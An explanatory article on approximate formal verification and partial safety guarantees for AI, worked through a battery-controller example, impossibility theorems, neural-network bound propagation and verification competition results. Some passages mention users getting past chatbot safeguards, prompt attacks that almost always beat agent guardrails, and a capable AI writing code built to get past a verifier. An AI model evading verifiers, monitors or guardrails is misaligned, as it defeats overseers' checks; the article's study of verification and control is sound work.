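# Approximate formal verification and partial guarantees for AI safety

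## What a formal guarantee says and what it depends on

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification. Chip designers use it on circuits, and aerospace engineers use it on aircraft controllers. AI safety researchers would like to use it to show that an advanced AI system will not cause serious harm. They cannot prove that a system will behave perfectly, because nobody can write down everything that good behaviour involves or describe the world exactly enough to work out what every action will lead to. So they try to prove weaker claims that would still be useful, for instance that an error stays below a certain size, or that a disaster has at most a certain probability. These are partial guarantees, and approximate formal verification is the attempt to produce them.

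### Specification, model and proof

Suppose an AI system controls a large battery on the electricity grid and decides when to charge it. The battery must stay at or below 60 °C. Engineers have modelled it as heating by at most 2 °C a minute. A backup cooler is available but takes one minute to start. The numbers are fictional, but the setting is fairly realistic. *Safeguarded AI*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, lists energy grid balancing as one domain where ARIA may demonstrate AI with "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety".

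The 60 °C limit is the specification, a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The figures for the heating and the cooler belong to the world model, the mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Both are inputs to a proof, so engineers have to get them from other sources, such as measurements or a manufacturer's data sheet.

Suppose the battery is at 40 °C and the AI proposes to charge it for ten minutes. The battery warms by at most 2 °C a minute, so it gains at most 20 °C and its temperature never exceeds 60 °C, which proves that the plan meets the specification. The proof covers all of the infinitely many ways the battery could warm up within that limit, whether steadily, in bursts, or slowly and then fast, without testing any of them.

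Testing works by sampling. If an engineer runs the same charging session a thousand times and the battery never passes 55 °C, that is good evidence about those sessions, but the engineer can only guess whether the battery will pass 55 °C in the next one, on the hottest afternoon of the year. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, lists common problems with testing: test data need labelling by hand, there is no adequate measure of how much a set of tests has covered, and the tests may bear little relation to the conditions of use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a recent example. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. If an autonomous car drives a million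 miles without trouble, that record supports predictions only while the roads stay as they were, and human drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

A proof covers every case its model allows, but no others. If an ageing battery heats by 3 °C a minute, the ten-minute session can end at 70 °C. The proof is still valid, but its premise that the battery heats by at most 2 °C a minute is false. Every formal guarantee about a physical system is therefore conditional, of the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". For the whole installation, the guarantee is roughly that if the battery never heats by more than 2 °C a minute, the thermometer is accurate, and the cooler starts within one minute and then stops the rise, then a controller that signals the cooler early enough keeps the battery at or below 60 °C. The original description omitted two of these conditions,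 the accurate thermometer and the cooler's power to stop the rise. Writing out the conditional is a good way to find such omissions.

The AI system needs a model too, and that model can also be wrong. A verifier might treat the numbers inside a neural network as exact real numbers, whereas the computer rounds them. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* dismisses such conclusions as completely irrelevant. That is a bit strong, since an engineer who knows the size of the rounding error can add it to the safety margin, but the guarantee then depends on someone doing so.

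A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be very hard. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. If people trusted that code, they would have good reason to accept a proof that nobody can follow, even from an AI system that nobody trusts. The proof then serves as a certificate, an object that anyone can check to confirm that a property holds. The checker cannot confirm that 2 °C a minute is the right figure.

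### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system or an action meets the specification under the world model. It is sound if it never approves anything that violates the specification, and complete if it approves everything that meets the specification.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects every charging plan is sound, and one that approves every plan is complete. Achieving both is harder, and for complicated systems designers usually keep soundness and give up some completeness. Suppose slow charging adds at most 1 °C a minute in the battery model, but the verifier assumes 2 °C a minute for every plan to keep the arithmetic simple. The AI proposes to charge slowly for twenty minutes, starting from 40 °C. Under the model the battery cannot exceed 60 °C, but the verifier computes a possible 80 °C and rejects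 the plan.

The verifier has used an over-approximation, a description that includes every behaviour that can occur and possibly some that cannot. Over-approximation preserves soundness, because a plan that is safe across the larger set of behaviours is also safe across the smaller one, but it produces some false alarms. For the battery, these can be worth accepting, since a false alarm loses some revenue and a false approval may destroy the battery. But participants at the Pennsylvania workshop worried that over-approximating the worst case could make systems so cautious that they become less safe. A battery that refuses to supply power during a grid emergency would be an example.

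### The Guaranteed Safe AI architecture

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the main attempt to extend this way of working to advanced AI. The paper, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, uses the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The AI system can remain a black box. For example, it might propose a charging plan, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it.

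The world model is needed because safety usually concerns outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only establish relations between the controller's inputs and outputs, for instance that it never orders more than five megawatts. The grid operator cares about the battery's temperature, and predicting how orders affect that temperature requires a model of the physics involved.

The paper's appendix defines the terms mathematically. A policy π chooses actions, possibly at random, based on everything the system has observed and done so far. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what may happen next. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*) and returns a range of values. The system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible set.

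For the battery, let ψ be the highest probability, over everything the model allows, that the temperature exceeds 60 °C within a year. The verifier might return a range for ψ of 0 to 0.0001, and the operator might permit any value below 0.001. The world model returns a set of distributions because designers often don't know enough to choose one. The battery model, for example, sets a maximum heating rate but doesn't assign probabilities to the rates below it.

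This definition allows for some risk of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantee", which can be a proof that the system always meets its specification, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. Uncertainty about the world model should carry through into the final figure, so that a less certain model yields a weaker guarantee. They think people should ideally decide how much risk to tolerate through collective deliberation. They compare the case with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper engineering theory later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade but did not eliminate them.

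Martinez Sune, in a forum discussion of the paper, points out that the specification can include the probability. One can then prove outright, given the model, that the chance of overheating is below one in ten thousand. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson responds to this line of thought by arguing that failure figures for real systems are only ever estimates. The disagreement is about how far anyone can trust a world model. ARIA's original programme thesis aimed to bring the risk from rogue AI down "to an acceptable level", and ARIA never promised certainty.

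Dalrymple and colleagues also rank versions of each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models run from Level 0 to Level 5:

- At Level 0 there is no explicit model, and the assumptions lie buried in the training data.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
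- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 requires formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law.
- At Level 5 there is again no model, this time because the guarantee holds in every possible world.

No useful claim about the battery's temperature could reach Level 5, since there are possible worlds in which batteries heat by 50 °C a minute. The paper places models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Experts can audit the figure of 2 °C a minute, as Level 3 requires, but nobody has derived it from the laws of physics.

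Verifiers are ranked from Level 0 to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to tools that inspect the system's internal states while searching for inputs that break it. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. At Level 8, the user also learns how much remains uncovered after a finite run. Level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability, relative to the world model, is no higher than the bound. An outright proof is the special case in which the bound is zero. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

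"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" holds that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. This is in tension with its own definition of Guaranteed Safe AI, which accepts asymptotic guarantees like those at Level 6. An asymptotic guarantee ensures only that the estimate will eventually be right, which is little help to an operator who must decide about the battery this afternoon.

Specifications have their own ranking, from Level 0 to Level 7. A Level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in all contexts. A limit of 60 °C covers far less and is much easier to write down.

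The three components are ranked separately, but a guarantee needs all of them. A Level 9 verifier working with a Level 1 world model proves a theorem only about a simulator. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that can be formally analyzed and whose error can be measured. For example, if engineers knew that the learned heating rate of 2 °C a minute was off by at most 0.5 °C, the verifier could allow for the error by using 2.5 °C instead.

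### Four ways to ask for less than perfection

Dalrymple himself doubts that the full programme will be ready in time. In January 2026 he told the Guardian, in an interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to assume AI systems are reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time", and that the next best thing is to "control and mitigate the downsides". In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, revised in May 2026, ARIA similarly cites faster AI progress than it had expected as its reason for moving £18 million from fine-tuning models into tooling. If time is short, it matters which weaker guarantees are worth having.

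The battery's exact peak temperature depends on the weather and on thousands of decisions by the AI, so computing it may be infeasible. A verifier can instead prove an upper bound. Suppose the true peak is 54 °C and the specification requires the battery to stay below 60 °C. Proving that the temperature never passes 59 °C is enough to show that the specification is met. If the verifier can prove only that the temperature never passes 300 °C, the bound is true but too loose to be useful, and researchers call it vacuous.

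Engineers can also replace "never" with "rarely" and prove that the battery has at most a one in ten thousand chance of passing 60 °C in any year. This failure probability is easy to confuse with confidence, which is how sure the engineers are of the figure. For example, they might be 99% confident that the yearly failure probability is below one in ten thousand.

Recovery requires proof that a backup controller, simple enough to verify, can always take over in time, even if the AI behaves badly. The recoverable set contains the states from which this controller can still keep the system safe. Because the cooler takes a minute to start, the switch must happen while the battery can still heat up for at least another minute without becoming unsafe. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the assumptions and limits still hold, must detect when to switch.

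Finally, designers can accept that the battery may overheat and burn, and prove a limit on the damage. If fire walls separate forty batteries, and the walls hold for longer than one battery can burn, a single fire destroys at most one battery. This is bounded failure, in which the probability, size or reach of a failure has a proven upper limit.

*Science of Safe AI* instead sorts formal guarantees by the strength of their claims. Worst-case guarantees hold in the most extreme situation that the assumptions allow. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Such guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events and are brittle when inputs drift from the assumed distribution. Confidence intervals strengthen them by giving a range of possible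 outcomes at a stated confidence level. *Science of Safe AI* treats runtime assurance as a complement to all of these, but a monitor often has no ground truth to compare against, so a faulty sensor makes the monitor wrong too.

The two ways of sorting guarantees are independent of each other. A recovery guarantee is worst-case if engineers assume the cooler always starts, and probabilistic if they allow for it failing once in a thousand calls. The workshop's list of formal guarantees omits limits on damage, although the report mentions a related defence against attacks, which is to build a model into a pipeline that isolates the harm the model can do. The omission is unfortunate because fire walls are the only protection in the battery example that still works after a fire starts.

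## What impossibility results rule out

It only makes sense to settle for partial guarantees if full ones are out of reach. Several authors claim to have proved that they are, using classical theorems from logic and computer science. Those theorems are correct, but they hold only under certain conditions, and some of the conclusions people draw from them don't follow.

### Rice's theorem

So far the AI in charge of the battery has proposed charging sessions that end after a few minutes. Suppose it instead writes a program to run the battery indefinitely. No verifier can tell from the code, for every such program, whether the program will ever overheat the battery.

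Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program M, we can write a second program that simulates M without touching the battery, then overheats the battery if M stops. The second program is dangerous exactly when M stops. A verifier that could always tell whether a program is dangerous could therefore tell whether any program stops, so no such verifier can exist.

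Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers "never outputs a number above five" but not "has fewer than a thousand lines", which anyone can check by counting. It assumes that programs may use unlimited time and memory, and that the verifier must answer correctly for all of them. It doesn't imply that any particular program can't be verified.

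Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns the outputs that a program computes. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) extends the analysis to visible actions a program takes while running, such as overheating a battery, and finds that a verifier can confirm that any dangerous program is dangerous by running it until it does the damage. But no sound verifier can confirm that every safe program is safe, because a program that has behaved well so far may misbehave at the next step. If the requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer, a verifier cannot even confirm all the violations, because a request that has waited an hour may still get its answer.

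Even very short programs can be hard to prove safe. For example, a program could check each even number above 2 in turn and overheat the battery if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program will pass any test that an engineer has time to run.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while watching for 128 steps missed none. This is only mildly reassuring, because a capable AI doesn't write code at random and might write code designed to get past the verifier.

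Operators can avoid Rice's theorem by stopping every program after, say, an hour. The verifier can then simulate the program for an hour and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that any verifier much faster than this on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. The proof uses a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, then overheats the battery if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act before the hour ends is wrong.

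### The cost of checking a neural network

An ordinary feedforward neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and always stops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. The obstacle is the amount of computation verification can require. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are passing on their inputs, the whole network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether it breaks a linear rule such as "the output never exceeds five megawatts". But *n* ReLUs allow up to 2^*n* combinations of units that pass on their inputs and units that output zero.

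Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of neural networks with ReLU activations is NP-complete. Once someone finds an input that violates a property, the violation is easy to confirm. But a method that could quickly determine, for every network, whether such an input exists would also quickly solve a huge range of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

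NP-completeness is a worst-case result. It gives us reason to expect that some networks will be too hard for any given verifier, but we can infer little from it about whether the network on a particular aircraft will be. Katz and colleagues also verified several properties of 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks. For example, they proved that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10^90 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search.

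### Sound, complete and tractable

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines these results into a trilemma, in which no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters. A verifier can have any two of these properties. An exact solver like Reluplex is sound and complete but may take exponentially long. Tools that compute quick outer bounds on a network's output are sound and tractable but reject some good networks. A verifier that approves every network is complete and tractable but unsound, because it also approves the bad ones.

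The trilemma follows from NP-completeness for ReLU networks, if P ≠ NP, and from Rice's theorem for systems that can run arbitrary programs. Agarwal adds a second theorem, intended to hold even if P = NP. A tractable verifier has time to observe a system's output on only finitely many inputs, which cannot settle how the system behaves on infinitely many. Agarwal therefore argues that a sound and tractable verifier must reject some aligned systems.

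Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and a system with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between those two values. A verifier that makes no query in that range cannot distinguish them, so if it is sound, it has to reject both.

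The *n* queries of such a verifier divide the interval from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 pieces, at least one of which has a width of 1/(*n* + 1) or more. All systems with θ inside that piece answer every query identically. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems is in the middle of the piece, a sound verifier must therefore reject them all, including the aligned half, which covers a range of θ at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. For nine queries, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, this width is 0.05. If the boundary is at 0.05, the verifier rejects every aligned system.

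The argument places the boundary wherever the verifier made no query, but a real verifier is given the boundary in its specification. If the boundary is 0.05, a single query at *x* = 0.05 is enough, because an output of 1 shows that θ is below 0.05. This verifier rejects only one aligned system, the one with θ exactly equal to 0.05. Even a verifier that isn't given the boundary can do better than the formula by choosing each query based on the previous answer. Nine rounds of halving locate θ within an interval of width 1/512, compared with 1/10 for the nine evenly spaced queries.

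A more basic problem is that the verifier may not need queries at all. Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself as input. Such a procedure can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and tractable. The second theorem doesn't rule it out, because the proof counts only queries. A verifier that reads θ can also distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without a query between them, contrary to Agarwal's claim that even a verifier able to solve every NP problem at once could not.

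The same confusion affects Agarwal's experiment, which used a fast bounding method to try to certify that a small network's output stays at or above 0.5 across a square of inputs. The network had two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The method succeeded on boxes covering up to 49% of the square and failed on boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirming the second theorem. But the bounding method works from the network's weights and makes no queries, so if it failed to certify any region where the output does stay at or above 0.5, the cause was over-approximation. An exact check would have been easy, because each ReLU corresponds to a line in the plane of inputs, 32 lines cut the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each.

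The second theorem matters more as a limit on black-box testing. Suppose an outside auditor can only send prompts to a company's model. For any model that answers all of those prompts well, another could give the same answers and behave terribly on every other prompt. An auditor who insists on soundness must then reject every model, however good. Auditors therefore need access to the weights, or they must accept some probability of error.

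### Arguments from Kolmogorov complexity

Two recent papers try to prove the stronger claim that some safe behaviour cannot be verified, regardless of computing power and access. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits.

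In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that a sound proof system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit. Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity above a billion bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and print the string. The program contains only the rules of the proof system and the number one billion, so it is far shorter than a billion bits. The string's complexity is therefore below a billion bits, and the system has proved something false.

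Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies Chaitin's incompleteness theorem to individual decisions by an AI system. A string *x* encodes the input, the output and the policy that the output must satisfy. Hasan proves that for large enough *n*, no fixed sound verifier can prove the statement "*x* complies with the policy, and the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* is greater than *n*". This is correct, but Chaitin had already shown that the second half of the statement can't be proved on its own. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions of high complexity. That doesn't follow, because it may still be easy to prove that *x* complies with the policy when its high complexity can't be proved.

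The battery is a counterexample. Its input could be a million random-looking thermometer readings, its output an order for three megawatts, and the policy a limit of five megawatts. The string as a whole may be very complex, and its complexity may be impossible to prove, but a verifier can still confirm compliance by checking that three is less than five.

Hasan takes the result as an argument for checking instances one by one. A self-driving car, for example, would attach to each manoeuvre a proof that it keeps the minimum stopping distance, and nobody would have to describe all safe manoeuvres in advance. This is a good design, but the corollary cannot justify it, because if a compliant decision had no proof in the verifier's system, the car would have no proof to attach. The better reason is that one charging session is much easier to check than everything a controller might ever do.

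*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies Chaitin's argument to guardrails, the filters and rules meant to stop an AI system from answering dangerous prompts. Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. According to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model…*, Vassilev's result implies that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules.

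Vassilev's proof doesn't establish that perfect guardrails are impossible. It constructs a true statement that the guardrails' checker cannot prove, namely that every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*, where *x* is a forbidden prompt. This statement is about the prompt's complexity, not its harmfulness, and a filter can block the prompt without any information about its complexity. For example, a filter could let through ten approved questions and block everything else. This filter is a finite set of rules, and if the ten answers are harmless, no prompt will extract a harmful one. The resulting chatbot would be nearly worthless. There may be a theorem that no *useful* chatbot can have perfect guardrails, but it would need a premise about usefulness, and Vassilev's theorem has none.

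Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. That version has the same gap and a second one. In one of the two cases in the proof, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, so the checker fails to prove it, as a sound checker should.

Vassilev cites much better evidence against guardrails than the theorem. In a large public competition, prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. That evidence alone makes it sensible to follow NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, limit the damage and recover quickly.

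### Replies, and the guarantees that survive

One reply to Rice's theorem is that it concerns arbitrary programs, which engineers don't have to build. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI systems produce proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only this code. An AI system that couldn't prove its program safe would have to write a different one, so it doesn't matter that some safe programs have no proof.

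I think this answers the theorem, but it greatly limits how systems can be built. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems of this kind will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They hope that AI tools will extract what neural networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Much depends on whether this works, because today's most capable AI systems are neural networks.

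Another reply is that deployed models are finite. Agarwal concedes that language models with fixed context windows and limited numerical precision fall outside Rice's theorem, which leaves NP-hardness as the relevant obstacle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) disputes that finiteness helps, citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. But the theorem puts no limit on the size of the structure, and a verifier could in principle check every state of a single machine of known size.

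In practice, though, finiteness helps very little, because a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* states, and a gigabyte is eight billion bits. Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct verifier for such machines needs on the order of 2^*m* steps for some programs, and at least roughly as much memory as the machines have.

The most useful response is to give up completeness. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs a verifier must approve from those it may approve. The operator needs only a checkable list that includes every program the verifier must approve and no dangerous ones. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs that extend an operating system's kernel, already works this way. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

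For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for a proof of its own safety under that rulebook and does something forbidden if it finds one. It never finds one, so it does nothing, and rejecting it is no practical loss. Losses among other programs depend heavily on the property being checked. In a test on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language, sound methods certified 98.2% for safety. For the requirement that published output not depend on a secret, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. The theorems don't establish how many useful AI systems a sound verifier would reject, which is the figure developers need.

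*A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (Floridi, 2025) proposes that the broader a system's scope, the less certain it can be. Specifically, it conjectures that certainty (one minus the worst-case probability of error) multiplied by scope (the Kolmogorov complexity of the possible inputs plus that of the possible outputs) never exceeds a constant *k*. This inequality is unproven and looks wrong as stated. Floridi puts *k* below 1, but complexity comes in whole bits, so no system covered by the inequality could be perfectly certain, however narrow its task. The paper also recommends putting a small verified component, such as a car's braking controller, inside a larger system that nobody can verify, which is more plausible than the formula.

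The theorems exclude a single verifier that takes any AI system and quickly and correctly reports whether it is safe. None of the partial guarantees needs one. A verifier that proves the battery never passes 59 °C has to be sound, but it may reject other safe designs. Black-box tests can bound the probability of failure if the operator accepts some chance that the bound is wrong. For recovery, engineers verify a deliberately simple backup controller, and the AI it replaces can be as complicated as they like. Fire walls limit the damage without anyone analysing the AI's code.

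Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. A finite record can confirm that the program did so, whatever it does later. No finite record can confirm that a program never overheats the battery, so the operator has to restrict which programs may run, limit their running time, or monitor them during operation.

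## Proving bounds on what a neural network can do

Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so most verifiers start by computing outer bounds on the network's output, an over-approximation that takes less computation. Much research has gone into tightening these bounds.

### Interval bounds

Suppose a tiny network decides how fast to charge the battery. Its inputs are the spare power on the grid, *x*₁, and the price of electricity, *x*₂, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its output *y* is an order in megawatts:

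- *h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y* = *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 1

The operator wants a proof that *y* never exceeds five. Interval bound propagation proves this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It finds the highest value of a weighted sum by taking the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the lowest value.

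The sum inside the first ReLU therefore lies between −1 and 2. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. The sum inside the second ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. This means *y* lies between 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which proves the property.

The method is sound because the first ranges are those of the inputs themselves, and each later range contains every value its neuron can take as long as the ranges before it do the same. It is also fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

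However, the true maximum of *y* is 4, which occurs when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. Interval arithmetic gives 5 because it combines the highest value of *h*₁, which requires a price of 1, with the highest value of *h*₂, which requires a price of 0. It tracks the range of each neuron but not the fact that both neurons depend on the same price. If the limit were 4.5 megawatts, the network would meet it, but interval arithmetic would fail to prove so.

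An extreme case is *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), for *x* between 0 and 1. This is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range [0, 1], and subtracting one range from the other gives [−1, 1]. In a deep network, each layer's overestimate builds on the previous layer's, and for large networks trained in the ordinary way the final bound is usually vacuous.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

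Linear relaxation bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier values, whereas interval arithmetic uses only numerical bounds. It then substitutes these functions backwards from the output to the inputs, so that terms from the same input can cancel.

A ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. Suppose the input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* is positive. Then ReLU(*z*) is at most *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), the line joining its values at *l* and *u*, and at least α*z* for any α between 0 and 1. If *l* is zero or more, the verifier needs no enclosure because ReLU(*z*) equals *z*.

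That settles the extreme case, because for *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) becomes *x* − *x*, which is 0. The problem is harder when *x* runs from −1 to 1. The upper line is now (*x* + 1)/2, so *y* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 − α*x*. With α = 0 this bound can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = ½ the *x* cancels and *y* is at most ½. By the same reasoning *y* is at least −½, which is just enough to prove |*y*| ≤ 0.5.

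In the battery network, the upper lines give *h*₁ ≤ (4*x*₁ + 2*x*₂)/3 and 2*h*₂ ≤ *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1. Adding these and the constant 1 shows that *y* is at most (7*x*₁ − *x*₂)/3 + 2. The highest value of this expression is 4.33, which proves that *y* stays within the 4.5-megawatt limit.

CROWN, from 2018, is a well-known method of this kind. Its successor α-CROWN searches for the values of α that give the tightest bounds. Both take more computation than intervals, because the verifier has to work backwards through the network to get each ReLU's range before it can draw the lines.

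To close the remaining gap, verifiers split the problem into cases. In the battery network, the cases depend on whether the number going into the first ReLU is negative. If it isn't, *h*₁ equals 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 exactly, and the bound on *y* simplifies to 3*x*₁ + 1, which is at most 4. If it is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* is at most 3. So *y* never exceeds 4, which is the true maximum.

In this method, called branch-and-bound, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With enough time it can settle any property of this sort, but *k* splits can produce 2^*k* cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN runs branch-and-bound on graphics processors, and the β in its name refers to a way of including the conditions that define each case in the linear bounds.

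A verifier can also split the inputs. In the extreme case, if we cut the range [0, 1] in half, plain intervals give [−0.5, 0.5] on each half, which proves the property |*y*| ≤ 0.5. Proving |*y*| ≤ 0.01 this way takes a hundred pieces, and a network with five inputs, each cut as finely, would need ten billion. Splitting inputs therefore suits networks with few inputs. For image networks, verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead.

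Results on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, give a rough idea of how much each step helps. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds and never splits, proved 54 of them. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines intervals with input splitting, proved 85. Some properties hold by such a wide margin that a crude bound is enough to prove them. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

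When splitting is necessary, it can take a very long time. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the problems for one network. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues respond to complaints about the computation required by arguing that nobody has to repeat a proof until the model changes. This is a fair point for an aircraft controller, but it helps less with a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks.

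### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it reaches no answer. All tools run on rented machines that cost the same.

The 2025 edition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, and α,β-CROWN came first among seven tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Here is how it did on seven of the benchmarks:

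| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules for the advice given to aircraft | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Power flow | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings break grid limits by no more than a tolerance | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | One class for a whole region of encoded sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
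| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | Same label after changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The 94% figure is somewhat inflated by the choice of benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without them the share falls to 91%. Kaulen built a new benchmark that included problems α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of its 60 instances.

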